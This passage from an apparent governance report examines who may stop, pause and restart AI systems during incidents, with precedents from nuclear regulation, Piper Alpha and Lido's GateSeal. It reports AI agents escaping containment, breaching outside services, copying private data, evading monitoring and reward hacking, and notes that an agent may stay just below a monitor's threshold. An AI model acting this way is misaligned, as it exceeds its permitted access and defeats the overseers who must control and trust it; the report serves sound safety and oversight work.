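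A duty to use the mechanism is more useful than a duty to have one, but it depends on the company noticing the threat. OpenAI did not notice the threat in July, and a court would have known no more than the company did. The same Russian article cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who wants independent overseers to examine a developer's inaction as well as the measures it takes. An overseer with that task would have had reason to look at the decision of 27 June while the agents were still working.

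In recommendations published on 18 November, California said that companies should develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that this power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves.

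The state would therefore step in only after a company had refused to act, and it would need to know about the refusal. The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. This is a large improvement, but a report could still come too late, since the entire breach of Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. "Refuse" also needs a definition, because in the hours between the alert and the first stop on 19 July, OpenAI had neither refused to act nor contained anything.

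The governor's announcement assigns the shutdown power to "the state". A bill will have to specify which office holds that power and who acts for the office at weekends. Legislators can introduce one from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign it. In the week of the announcement, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Under Anthropic's plan, the official who asks a court to suspend a model could therefore already be suing its developer, which would make it easy for the developer to attack his motives.

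### Limits on emergency powers

A power to order shutdowns can outlast the danger that justified it. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urges legislators to set limits on such powers before an AI emergency occurs. Legislators wrote many state emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but the definitions often include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. A governor who invoked such a law over AI might be able to suspend regulatory statutes or commandeer private property.

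The commentary draws on two examples from the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, which made the argument over limiting them more partisan than it needed to be.

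Cato would require objective evidence of an emergency, perhaps a finding by a technical body independent of the company involved. An AI laboratory's internal warning would not be enough on its own. An emergency declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would also specify which powers a governor may use in an AI incident.

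State limits would not have applied to the federal order of June 2026, whose restriction lasted nineteen days. Under a similar federal limit of 14 days, lawmakers would have had to vote on the restriction, and the government would have had to show them evidence that it never made public.

But independent evidence takes time to gather. METR and Redwood Research published their review of the Hugging Face attack more than six weeks after the attack began, and an order that had to wait for such a review would come too late to stop agents that are already running. Cato maintains that a governor could still respond in the first hours. The most workable version would let the official act at once but require the independent finding to keep the order in force.

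The expiry date is harder to defend when the system is hostile. If an order lapses because nobody voted, the company may switch the system back on even if nobody has fixed it. A 14-day period can easily end before anyone has done the verification that Gruetzemacher wants. Lawmakers could let the official's sweeping emergency powers expire on schedule but keep the system off until someone approves the restart on technical grounds.

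### What developers publish about their own decisions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, gives final decisions on deployment to "the CEO or a person designated by them". The CEO or designee appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, normally for a year, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The CEO can also decide without the group's advice, so its members cannot block a decision by withholding it. The board may reverse a decision afterwards.

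One person can therefore approve a release over the objections of every adviser. This could also make a stop faster, because the CEO need not wait for a committee. Under the framework's fast track for severe risks that develop rapidly, the advisory group handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with the CEO or designee.

"A person designated by them" is the closest thing to a deputy in these rules. The framework's appendix on decision-making does not rank possible designees or specify when a designation begins and ends. Nor does it specify who decides if the CEO is unreachable and has designated nobody. The company may well have settled these questions internally.

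The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Perez recounts that the company paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. Development continued. Whoever has authority to order a halt also needs to know which activities it must stop.

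The *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff assess a report, determine its severity and notify the appropriate teams, which investigate and contain the incident. The framework does not reproduce the plan itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether it names a person with stop authority, sets a quorum or lists deputies. In August, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause and restore systems, which suggests that the existing rules were not clear enough.

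OpenAI's governance framework lists seven roles and bodies that may propose changes to it, from the head of preparedness to the general counsel. It also mentions approval by several people as a control on access to unreleased model weights. OpenAI publishes no comparable detail about who has authority to stop a model.

Perez examined the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both concentrate on decisions about development and release. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind responds to unacceptable risk by withholding deployment. Perez found that neither policy covers a model already running, so neither specifies who could stop one during an incident.

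Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes a little closer. It requires developers to ensure that the people responsible for oversight can understand when and how to interrupt a system. It also asks for a description of the plan for returning to an earlier version, including how long that takes. But it also does not require developers to build the means of interruption.

Anthropic clearly has arrangements that its scaling policy does not set out. Infobae reports that Anthropic told California it already has processes for critical incidents and rapid shutdown. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model in February after finding reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. In April, it had frozen some of its training environments. It announced neither measure at the time. Somebody at Anthropic evidently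 had the authority to order both.

Companies have a good reason not to name the people who can restart a model, since a public list would help anyone who wanted to impersonate or bribe them. But they can still publish the rules for who decides. A company could state, for example, that any on-call responder may stop a test run, or that the head of security takes over when the CEO cannot be reached within ten minutes. Regulators could then ask whether the company had followed its rules, and an employee who stopped a run could cite them to justify the decision.

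## Who may order a stop

An organisation can assign the authority to stop an AI system in four ways. It can let any on-call responder order a stop, reserve that authority for one named officer, require an approval quorum, or let software stop the system without human approval. These arrangements differ in speed and in who is accountable for a mistaken stop or a failure to stop.

### Four arrangements

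Giving one named officer the authority to order a stop makes accountability simple. Everyone else reports to that officer, who is clearly responsible if, for example, an AI payment agent is left running all night. The arrangement fails when the officer can't be reached, such as during a flight, and it fails less visibly when staff hesitate to wake the officer.

It also fails if the rules name a different officer for different situations. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had an offshore installation manager, who was in charge while the rig was working on a well, and a ship's master, who was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency. On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on board, killing eleven people. According to the US Coast Guard's 2011 report, command did not pass to the master at once, and he asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect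 the rig from the well. The delay may not have changed the outcome, since the crew activated the disconnect system within minutes and it failed, probably because the explosions had already damaged its cables. Still, a rule that transfers authority "in an emergency" only works if somebody declares the emergency. A company has the same problem if it puts its head of product in charge of an agent on normal days and its head of security in charge during incidents.

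If any one of several people may stop the system (1-of-n), a single absence hardly matters. It is easy to identify who ordered a stop, but much harder to hold anyone accountable for a missed one, because each person can say they expected someone else to act. The riders on the Boston escalator were in this position. An organisation can fix this by making one person on each shift responsible for deciding, while everyone else on the list keeps the right to order a stop. The remaining weakness is that the most nervous person on the list sets the threshold for stopping the system.

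When a stop order needs a quorum of two or more, the people who sign it share the blame if the alert proves harmless, which may make each of them more willing to sign. But unless the organisation records refusals, a missed stop can look afterwards as if nobody had asked for one. A quorum also takes time, and the agent keeps working while the responder finds a second approver, explains the alert and persuades them.

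Software can order a stop in two ways. An automatic stop occurs when a measurement crosses a limit, such as more than three changes of bank details in ten minutes. A default-to-stop rule, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, orders a stop when someone misses a deadline. In both cases, a person made the decision earlier by choosing the limit or the deadline. That person should answer for the result, along with anyone who later switched the mechanism off. An automatic stop fails if the monitor cannot detect the problem, and a default-to-stop rule fails if no alert starts the countdown.

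### The case for one person

The destruction of the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha shows how little time there may be to order a stop. An explosion hit the platform at about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, and 167 men died. Two neighbouring platforms, Tartan and Claymore, sent their oil into the same pipeline to shore. Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* (2018) that a shutdown valve on Piper Alpha's export line apparently did not close tightly, so the neighbours' oil flowed backwards onto the burning platform. The oil fed a pool of fire beneath the gas pipes, and the first of them burst at about 22:20. Tartan began to shut down its oil production only at about 22:40, and Claymore at about 23:00.

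Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the oil lines earlier would probably have made a difference, but that Piper Alpha could not be saved once the first gas pipe burst. These judgements leave about twenty minutes in which a stop could have done much good, and Tartan stopped about twenty minutes after that. A manager who spent the first twenty minutes looking for a second signature would also have stopped too late to help much.

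The reason the neighbours were late is less clear. In a common retelling, their managers were waiting for permission from shore. Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to the loss of communications, which the first explosions cut. Road Safety Education Victoria's classroom handout, *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha*, blames company pressure to maintain production. The engineers' account deserves more weight because it draws on the public inquiry, but both explanations could be true, and they call for different remedies. If the managers feared the consequences of stopping, they needed clear authority to act alone and protection afterwards. If they did not know how bad the fire was, authority would not have helped them much, and they needed a rule that treated losing contact with a connected platform as a reason to stop. An equivalent rule for an AI agent would pause it when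 its monitoring stops reporting.

American nuclear regulation gives firmer support for single-person authority because it specifies how many people must agree before a plant breaks its own rules in an emergency. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, a plant may depart from its licence if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires at least one licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand. The rule covers any reasonable protective action, so it is a precedent for emergency authority in general, not only for shutdowns.

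Before this rule, a plant could never depart from its licence. In proposing the change, NRC (1982) noted that plants were understandably reluctant to act against their licences, even in an emergency. The problem had come to light during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when operators needed to close off the accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the reactor, to keep the nitrogen out of the core. The plant's technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need for it. A company's rules for AI agents will have similar gaps. A responder may find that the only way to stop an agent is to shut down a server that the rules forbid him to touch. A clause like paragraph (x) would let him shut it down.

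A review group had recommended that the most senior plant and government staff available should agree to any departure. NRC decided against requiring its own staff's consent because there would be no time to get it and the government staff on site might not be qualified to give it. The requirement would also tend to shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator. Similarly, if a responder at an AI company needs a vice-president's consent to stop a system, he may come to see safety as the vice-president's job.

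The rule does set a minimum level of competence. Commissioner Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to make the decision because he believed ordinary operators weren't trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications. A senior operator can therefore decide alone, but an ordinary operator needs one other person's approval. NRC's draft clarification, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), adds that anyone above the senior operator may also decide, without an operator's licence or the senior operator's agreement. Some plants had adopted a template that required approval from both the emergency director and a senior operator, which the draft treats as a plant's own choice.

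The draft's rule that the decision passes to more senior staff when they are available would suit AI incidents less well. In a company, the senior person may be on the phone with a poor understanding of what is happening, and a responder who expects her to take over the decision may wait for her to make it. It seems better to let a superior order a stop that the responder has not ordered, but to treat any attempt to cancel a stop as a restart, which has its own rules.

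eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), from the online edition of federal regulations, contains nearly the same emergency power in a newer set of rules for commercial nuclear plants. Regulators have kept the arrangement for more than four decades, which shows that they trust it but not how often a lone approver made the right decision.

### False stops and the people who depend on a system

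Someone who can stop a system alone will sometimes stop it needlessly. How much evidence she should have first depends on the cost of a needless stop and the harm a justified one would prevent. Suppose a misbehaving agent would lose the company £200,000 an hour, while pausing a healthy one for an hour would cost £5,000 in late work. Pausing is worthwhile, on average, if the chance that the alert is real exceeds C ÷ (H + C), where C is the cost of a needless pause and H is the harm a justified pause would prevent. Here, the threshold is 5,000 ÷ 205,000, or about 2.4 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if C and H were equal. One person's suspicion is therefore enough for a cheap stop, but a tired responder with a single alert probably doesn't have enough evidence for an expensive one.

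An organisation can make many stops less disruptive by limiting what they shut down. In the invented case, the head of finance objected to a stop because the agent also paid wages at 6:00. If the agent had used separate credentials for suppliers and wages, the responder could have revoked the supplier credentials at 2:10 and left the wages alone. But somebody would have had to separate them beforehand, and that work is dull and easy to postpone. A limited stop is the wrong choice if nobody knows how far the problem goes. An agent that has lost one route may look for another, as OpenAI's agents did after 7 July. The responder therefore needs the authority to widen the stop without a new round of approvals.

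Small stops do not solve the problem that a hospital may rely on a model its developer wants to switch off. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer discovers that people are using its model to run a campaign against a small nation's government and to steal trade secrets. The head of its security operations centre, which typically runs around the clock, takes the matter to the chief information security officer. The developer then limits how many requests customers can make each hour. It exempts safety-critical customers on a list drawn up in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies, and contacts any it left off the list to discuss switching them to other systems.

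The list of exempt customers has to exist before an incident, because nobody can work out during one which of several thousand customers runs an ambulance service. But exemptions are only safe if the danger comes from other users. If the model itself has become unreliable, a hospital may have more reason than most customers to stop using it. It then needs a fallback, such as an older model that the developer keeps ready or a paper procedure for staff. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers' contracts to reserve the right to restrict a model, so that customers know they need a fallback.

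A stop can still cause trouble for the person who orders it. Responders who halt a training run on a false alarm have to face the researchers the next morning, but they usually hear nothing more about it if they let the run continue. This makes people more likely to miss a necessary stop, even if the policy gives them full authority. The NRC dealt with a similar fear by promising to review each emergency departure afterwards and to take enforcement action only if the plant had behaved unreasonably given all the circumstances. The plant also had to telephone the regulator, before acting if time allowed and otherwise as soon as possible.

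An AI company could adopt most of this. Anyone who orders a stop would report it immediately, and someone outside the team would review it within a day, asking what the responder knew at the time. A reasonable stop would not count against the responder, even if the alert proved harmless. Because "reasonable" is vague, the company should also publish some examples of reasonable stops internally. The NRC admitted that its proposal gave plants little guidance on when they could use the power, and asked for comments on this. The review should also cover alerts that did not lead to a stop, because people will be less willing to order one if only those who do so have to explain themselves.

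### Insiders, impostors and the most alarmed judge

Anyone who can stop a system alone could do so maliciously, and so could anyone who impersonates them. They might want to demand a ransom, or to disable a defence such as an AI agent that looks for intruders or blocks fraudulent payments. When a stop pauses a defence like this, the work should switch to a simpler tool or a human team. A company can limit the damage further by letting each person stop only the systems they are responsible for, requiring a security key instead of a name in a chat channel, and telling everyone else on the list whenever somebody uses the power. Requiring a second approver would make abuse harder, but it would also obstruct every honest stop, so it makes more sense to require one only for stops that are hard to reverse.

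Honest people can also order a stop by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which several people each judge independently whether an action would do more good than harm, and any one of them can take it for the whole group. The action goes ahead if even one person overestimates its value badly enough, although the group's average judgement may be sound. This becomes more likely as more people are able to act. If five responders each have a 5 per cent chance of misreading a harmless alert as grounds for a stop, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one orders a stop is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With twenty responders, it is about 64 per cent.

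Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should talk to each other before acting, or give less weight to their own judgement if nobody else has acted. This is good advice for deciding whether to publish dangerous research, where a month's delay may matter little, but it can be harmful during an incident. The first person to notice an attack will always find that nobody else has acted, and if she takes this as evidence that she is wrong, she will wait. A company can instead keep the list short and ask people to post a question in the incident channel if the harm is slow enough to allow it.

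The unilateralist's curse is also worst when the group cannot undo the action. Nobody can take back a published recipe for a weapon, but colleagues can review a pause within an hour, so the most alarmed responder decides only what happens for that hour. Letting any one person restart a system alone would be much more dangerous, because the most optimistic person would decide, possibly during an attack.

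### Stops that expire

A time limit can reduce the harm from a mistaken or malicious stop. Lido, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency to help run the Ethereum network, has built such a limit into its software. Holders of Lido's token govern the service by votes that take days, which is too slow when a thief is exploiting a bug, so they have given a small committee a tool called GateSeal. If enough committee members sign, GateSeal immediately pauses certain parts of the service, such as withdrawals. The pause lasts a fixed number of days and then ends automatically, which gives the token holders time to vote on a repair or a longer pause.

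Each GateSeal works only once. After the committee uses it, the token holders must supply a new one before the committee can pause anything again, so a rogue committee cannot freeze people's money indefinitely by renewing the pause. An unused GateSeal expires on a set date, which forces the token holders to consider periodically whether the committee should keep its power. However, an attacker could exploit the single-use limit by provoking a pause with a minor attack and launching a serious one after the pause ends, when the committee may have nothing left to stop it with.

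GateSeal requires a quorum and limits how long a pause lasts because a pause locks up other people's money. A company that wants one responder to be able to pause an agent could drop the quorum and keep the time limit, but it should be more careful about copying the automatic restart. Lido's service resumes if nobody acts, which is sensible if the pause itself is the main danger to users. An agent that may be working against its overseers should not restart just because nobody made a decision in time. For AI systems, it is safer to let the responder's authority expire while the stop stays in force. After four hours, say, the decision would pass to a larger group, which must either approve a restart or take responsibility for keeping the system down. If the group failed to meet, its members would be accountable for the delay.

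### Whether a monitor may stop a system alone

If an agent can empty an account in thirty seconds, only software can stop it in time. Nuclear plants are more dangerous, and their rules already let software refuse an unsafe demand on its own. Under the newer rules in the eCFR, a plant may adjust its output to follow demand for electricity only if at least one of an automatic protection system, an automated control system, or a human operator can immediately refuse a demand that could challenge safe operation. If the plant relies on the automatic protection system for this, the system must use more cautious limits than those that normally protect the reactor, so that it refuses a risky demand well before the reactor needs an emergency shutdown.

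An AI company can use two limits in the same way. At the lower limit, the monitor might block a payment or pause the agent and page a responder. At the higher one, it might revoke the agent's credentials. This works best where a mistaken stop does little harm.

Piper Alpha also shows that people may switch off an automatic safeguard when a false alarm could hurt someone. The platform's fire pumps could start automatically, but the crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the sea, because a pump might suck a diver towards its intake. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time. On the night of the explosion, smoke and flames kept the men from reaching the controls, and the platform's own system put no water on the fires. Macleod and Richardson caution that the explosion may have damaged the system anyway, and add that other platforms used a manual override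 only when divers were working close to the intakes.

The crew had a good reason for each override, but leaving the pumps on manual so much of the time was dangerous. A research team whose training run has stopped on three false alarms in a week also has a good reason to switch off the monitor. The company should make it easy to switch the monitor off for one experiment and a fixed number of hours, but ensure that someone outside the team notices if it is left off indefinitely. It should also find out why the alarms were false.

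Monitors have weaknesses that people do not share. An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic stop can trigger it at will, for instance by submitting four changes of bank details in ten minutes. An agent that learns the threshold may stay just below it. A monitor also measures only what somebody thought to measure. People therefore need the right to stop a system because something looks wrong, even if every measurement is within its limits.

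People also have to decide beforehand what the monitor may do and what condition it should leave the system in. If it halts the payment agent partway through a transfer, money may have left one account without reaching the other. During the incident, people decide whether to widen the stop, and they check whether it worked. On Piper Alpha, a shutdown valve failed to close tightly, and the oil that leaked through fed the fire. People also decide when the system may run again. A monitor that could lift its own stops would restart the agent as soon as the measurement returned to normal, which might only mean that the agent had finished.

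### Assigning five stops

Scope, reversibility and speed of harm usually lead to the same choice of who may order a stop. Blocking a request is small, easy to undo and often urgent, so software should do it. Withdrawing a model from every customer is harder to assign, because the harm may be fast while the stop is broad and slow to reverse. Requiring two senior officers to agree protects the hospitals and businesses that depend on the model, but Anthropic had only 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June, and a second officer may not answer within that time. If the second officer cannot be reached by a short deadline, the first should therefore be able to withdraw the model alone. But if the second officer answers and refuses, the model should stay available under whatever narrower restrictions the responders have already imposed.

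The table applies these judgements to the five stops described at the start. The deadlines are illustrative, and a company whose training runs can access the internet should treat the fourth row as urgently as the second.

| Stop | Scope and reversibility | Speed of harm | Who may order it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one request or output | One user; the next request goes through | Seconds | An automatic filter | Nobody can review each request in time, and a mistake costs one answer |
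| Pause one agent | One agent's tasks; resumes after a check | Seconds to minutes | A monitor, or any one on-call responder; the agent also pauses if nobody answers an alert within ten minutes | A short pause is usually much cheaper than a missed stop |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | Every service they open; new ones may take hours | Minutes | Any one on-call responder, who must at once call the owners of other systems that share them; a monitor, at its higher limit, if no other system shares them | Stolen money and data are hard to recover, but shared credentials can cut off healthy systems |
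| Halt a training run | Internal; restarts from the last saved state | Usually hours or days | Any one on-call responder from safety, security or research; the run also halts if nobody clears a severe alert by the deadline | No customer loses service, and researchers who want the run to finish should not be able to block a stop |
| Withdraw a model from all customers | Every customer; returns in stages | Minutes to weeks | Two senior officers; one alone if the other cannot be reached within 15 minutes | A mistake can harm people who had no part in the decision, but an absent officer should not keep a dangerous model running |

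## Who may approve recovery and restart

Suppose the responder in the invented case pauses the payment agent at 2:15 a.m., which he may do alone. By 2:30 the head of finance is asking him to restart it so that it can pay the wages. The responder should not be able to approve the restart by himself.

### Why a restart needs more people

Waiting for a second approver costs less once the agent has stopped. On the earlier figures, a misbehaving agent loses £200,000 an hour, while a paused healthy agent costs £5,000 an hour in late work. Spending ten minutes finding a colleague therefore costs about £33,000 before a stop and about £830 before a restart.

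Approving a restart also requires much more confidence than stopping the agent. The 2.4 per cent threshold that let one person stop the agent on a suspicion also applies to keeping it down, so the approvers should be almost 98 per cent sure that the agent is safe before they approve a restart. One tired person at half past two rarely has good grounds for that much confidence.

The responder could stop the agent because of what it was doing, without knowing why it was doing it. Whoever restarts it needs either an explanation or a barrier that works regardless of the cause. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, it had repaired the weakness it knew about, but the leaders in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

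The people whose work has stopped are often the ones who most want a restart, and they usually know the system best. They are essential to the repair, but they should not be the only ones who judge it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about training environments (simulated tasks a model practises on), so flawed environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic doesn't attribute these mistakes to pressure to keep training, but by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. The person who ordered the stop also has an interest, because a long outage can make that decision look wiser.

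### When staying down is dangerous

The case for a slow restart weakens when the outage does serious harm. If late wages raised the cost of a paused agent to £100,000 an hour, the threshold would rise from 2.4 per cent to a third, and much weaker evidence would justify a restart. If an AI system sorts emergency calls, an extra hour of review may lead to deaths.

An interim service can remove most of the urgency to restart. A payroll clerk could send wages through the bank's website, and call handlers could go back to a printed checklist. OpenAI did something similar for its researchers after the Hugging Face attack. It paused any use of its most advanced models in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet through tools. Fairly quickly, it opened a more limited and secure way to run code while it examined the rest.

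An older model is a convenient substitute, but it may have the same fault as the model it replaces. The research model caused most of the damage in July, but OpenAI found that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had also reproduced an exploit and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Anyone who approves an older model as a fallback should therefore check whether it had the same training, credentials and tools as the one that failed. They should check before an incident, while there is time for testing.

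When no substitute exists, one senior officer should be able to approve a limited restart for a few hours, with a person checking each consequential action. After that, the full group of approvers would take over the decision.

### The recovery sequence

Recovery works best as a series of small approvals, each covering one question. The table shows one workable way to divide them for an agent like the one in the invented case.

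| Step | Who approves it | What they must see |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Incident commander | Copies of the logs, instructions, permissions and exact model version, held where neither the agent nor its team can alter them |
| Establish the cause | Lead investigator and an engineer from another team | An explanation that fits the whole timeline, or a written admission that the cause is unknown |
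| Repair | The system's owner and a security engineer | The change itself, and proof that every running copy has it |
| Test | A security reviewer outside the owner's team | The old failure reproduced without the repair and absent with it, and a successful test of the stop mechanism |
| Resume a limited part | The restart quorum, including an independent member | All the earlier results, the limits on the agent, and the conditions for stopping it again |
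| Watch | The independent member approves the end of the watch; any on-call responder may stop the agent sooner | Records covering a full cycle of work, including any gaps in monitoring |
| Widen | The restart quorum, at each large increase | The results of the smaller stage, and what the larger one adds |

Preserving evidence comes first because a repair can destroy it. When OpenAI rebuilt its Artifactory service in July, it also cleared the agents' message board. Enough records survived for the company to quote posts from the board later, but a team that wipes a server to restore service may lose such records. Preserved records also help people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity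 by its agents.

After two failures at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey, American nuclear plants learned to connect the second step to the decision to restart. On 22 February 1983, the reactor's automatic shutdown, or trip, failed. An operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff did not notice the failure and restarted the plant. On 25 February the automatic trip failed again, and an operator shut the reactor down about 30 seconds later. The staff discovered the first failure only after the second.

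The NRC responded with Generic Letter 83-28, which required plants to describe how they reviewed unplanned shutdowns before restarting. Each plant had to set out its criteria for a restart, the authority and qualifications of the reviewers, and how they would compare plant records with expected behaviour. It also needed criteria for seeking an independent assessment. In the letter's example, a plant that could not positively identify the cause of a shutdown would consult a competent group, such as its review committee, before anyone authorised a restart.

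After an ordinary reactor trip, a nuclear plant's own staff decide when to restart. If the reactor has exceeded a safety limit, US federal rules forbid operation until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorises it. An AI company could similarly let its own staff approve most restarts but require outside consent after the worst incidents. It would have to define those incidents beforehand, because engineers have measurable limits for a reactor's temperature and pressure but nothing as settled for an AI agent's behaviour.

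A good account of the cause explains both why the system looked for a way round its limits and how it found one. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The July repair left the agents with the same apparently impossible tasks, and so with the same reason to look for another way round their limits.

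Proof that a fix has been installed matters because a fix can exist without reaching the systems that need it. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

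For the fourth step, testers can recreate the conditions of the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting security infrastructure nearby for the model to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach that infrastructure in 56 per cent of tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. This is useful evidence about one kind of failure, but much weaker evidence about how a model would respond to temptations the testers did not think of.

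Testers also need to try the stop mechanism before anyone relies on it again, because a restart is much riskier if the approvers cannot count on being able to stop the system a second time. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch failed during the September escape.

The limited stage should avoid irreversible actions. The payment agent might prepare payments for a person to release, first for one supplier and then for twenty. Monitoring has to cover whole tasks, because each action can look harmless by itself. After one of its models worked around a security scanner, OpenAI introduced monitoring that follows the direction of an entire session and can pause it, according to IT Brief UK.

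The monitoring period must also be long enough for the original trigger to recur. If the agent went wrong while processing month-end invoices, a weekend without problems is little evidence that the fault is fixed.

### Steps that nobody can reverse

A company can reverse most recovery steps, for example by pausing an agent again, withdrawing its new credentials or returning to an earlier version. But if it deletes a model's weights or the only copy of its logs, an investigator who later needs them cannot get them back.

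Isolating a dangerous model usually gives the same immediate protection as deleting it, and keeps the model available for investigation. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind the July attack, so its investigators could compare the model's behaviour with its training records. They learned from this comparison that probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs that produced the model.

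Anthropic's rollback in February was a milder form of reversal. Its model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn it again. A company that rolls back a model should keep the discarded versions in isolation, because they may be the best evidence of how the problem began.

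No single person should be able to delete weights or logs during recovery, and the team under investigation should have no vote on deletion. Two approvers from outside that team could authorise it after a waiting period, once the investigators confirm in writing that they no longer need the material. If a thief is copying the weights from a server, responders can wipe that server at once, provided a secure copy exists elsewhere. Private data in the logs may justify restricting who can read them, or removing that data on legal advice, but seldom justifies deleting the logs entirely.

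### How OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work in 2026

After the July attack, OpenAI decided workload by workload what could safely resume. Some research restarted under new controls, while other work needed further changes. The company moved safety and alignment research to the more secure environments before other work, which seems sensible because that research could inform later decisions. It required enough separate barriers that a breach of one workload or service would not by itself give access to the internet or another internal network.

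OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. This resembles the recovery sequence in the table, although OpenAI has not published the results that persuaded it to restart the large run.

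OpenAI announced the restart without identifying who approved it. Two days earlier, the company was still promising to clarify who could approve a restart.

In September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after a research model found a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups and used it to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company responded by cutting its research environments off from the internet and having teams of agents try to break out of them. OpenAI resumed both activities on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

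The test showed that OpenAI had good reason to wait. Its agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and services OpenAI had misconfigured. The company says it fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would catch, could still exist, so the restart relied heavily on the monitors working.

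On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. It isn't clear whether any of the flaws remained open on 1 October. An independent approver could have asked for that verification before training resumed.

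Anthropic also brought work back in stages after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It briefly paused its own cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused those run by outside partners for "several weeks", as Reuters reported. During the pause, it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched records of recent evaluations for earlier escapes and moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation.

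Outside partners had to accept new conditions. Before a series of tests, they should check that each task can be solved and have the model try to break out of its environment, ideally with a second sealed environment around it. The environment has no internet access by default, and partners verify this before every evaluation.

Higher-risk training environments returned more slowly. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed after a pause of several weeks, but some environments were waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier. Anthropic had used a similar approach in April, when it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, and each of these had to be repaired and given a new certification before it could enter another training run.

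The evaluations restarted before Anthropic had fully determined the cause. On 31 August it still did not know whether the models had realised they were on the real internet, and METR had not yet carried out its planned review. In a later analysis, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. Resuming was still defensible if the new barriers would hold regardless of the models' motives. Returning to the old arrangement, which had relied largely on a single barrier, would have been much harder to defend.

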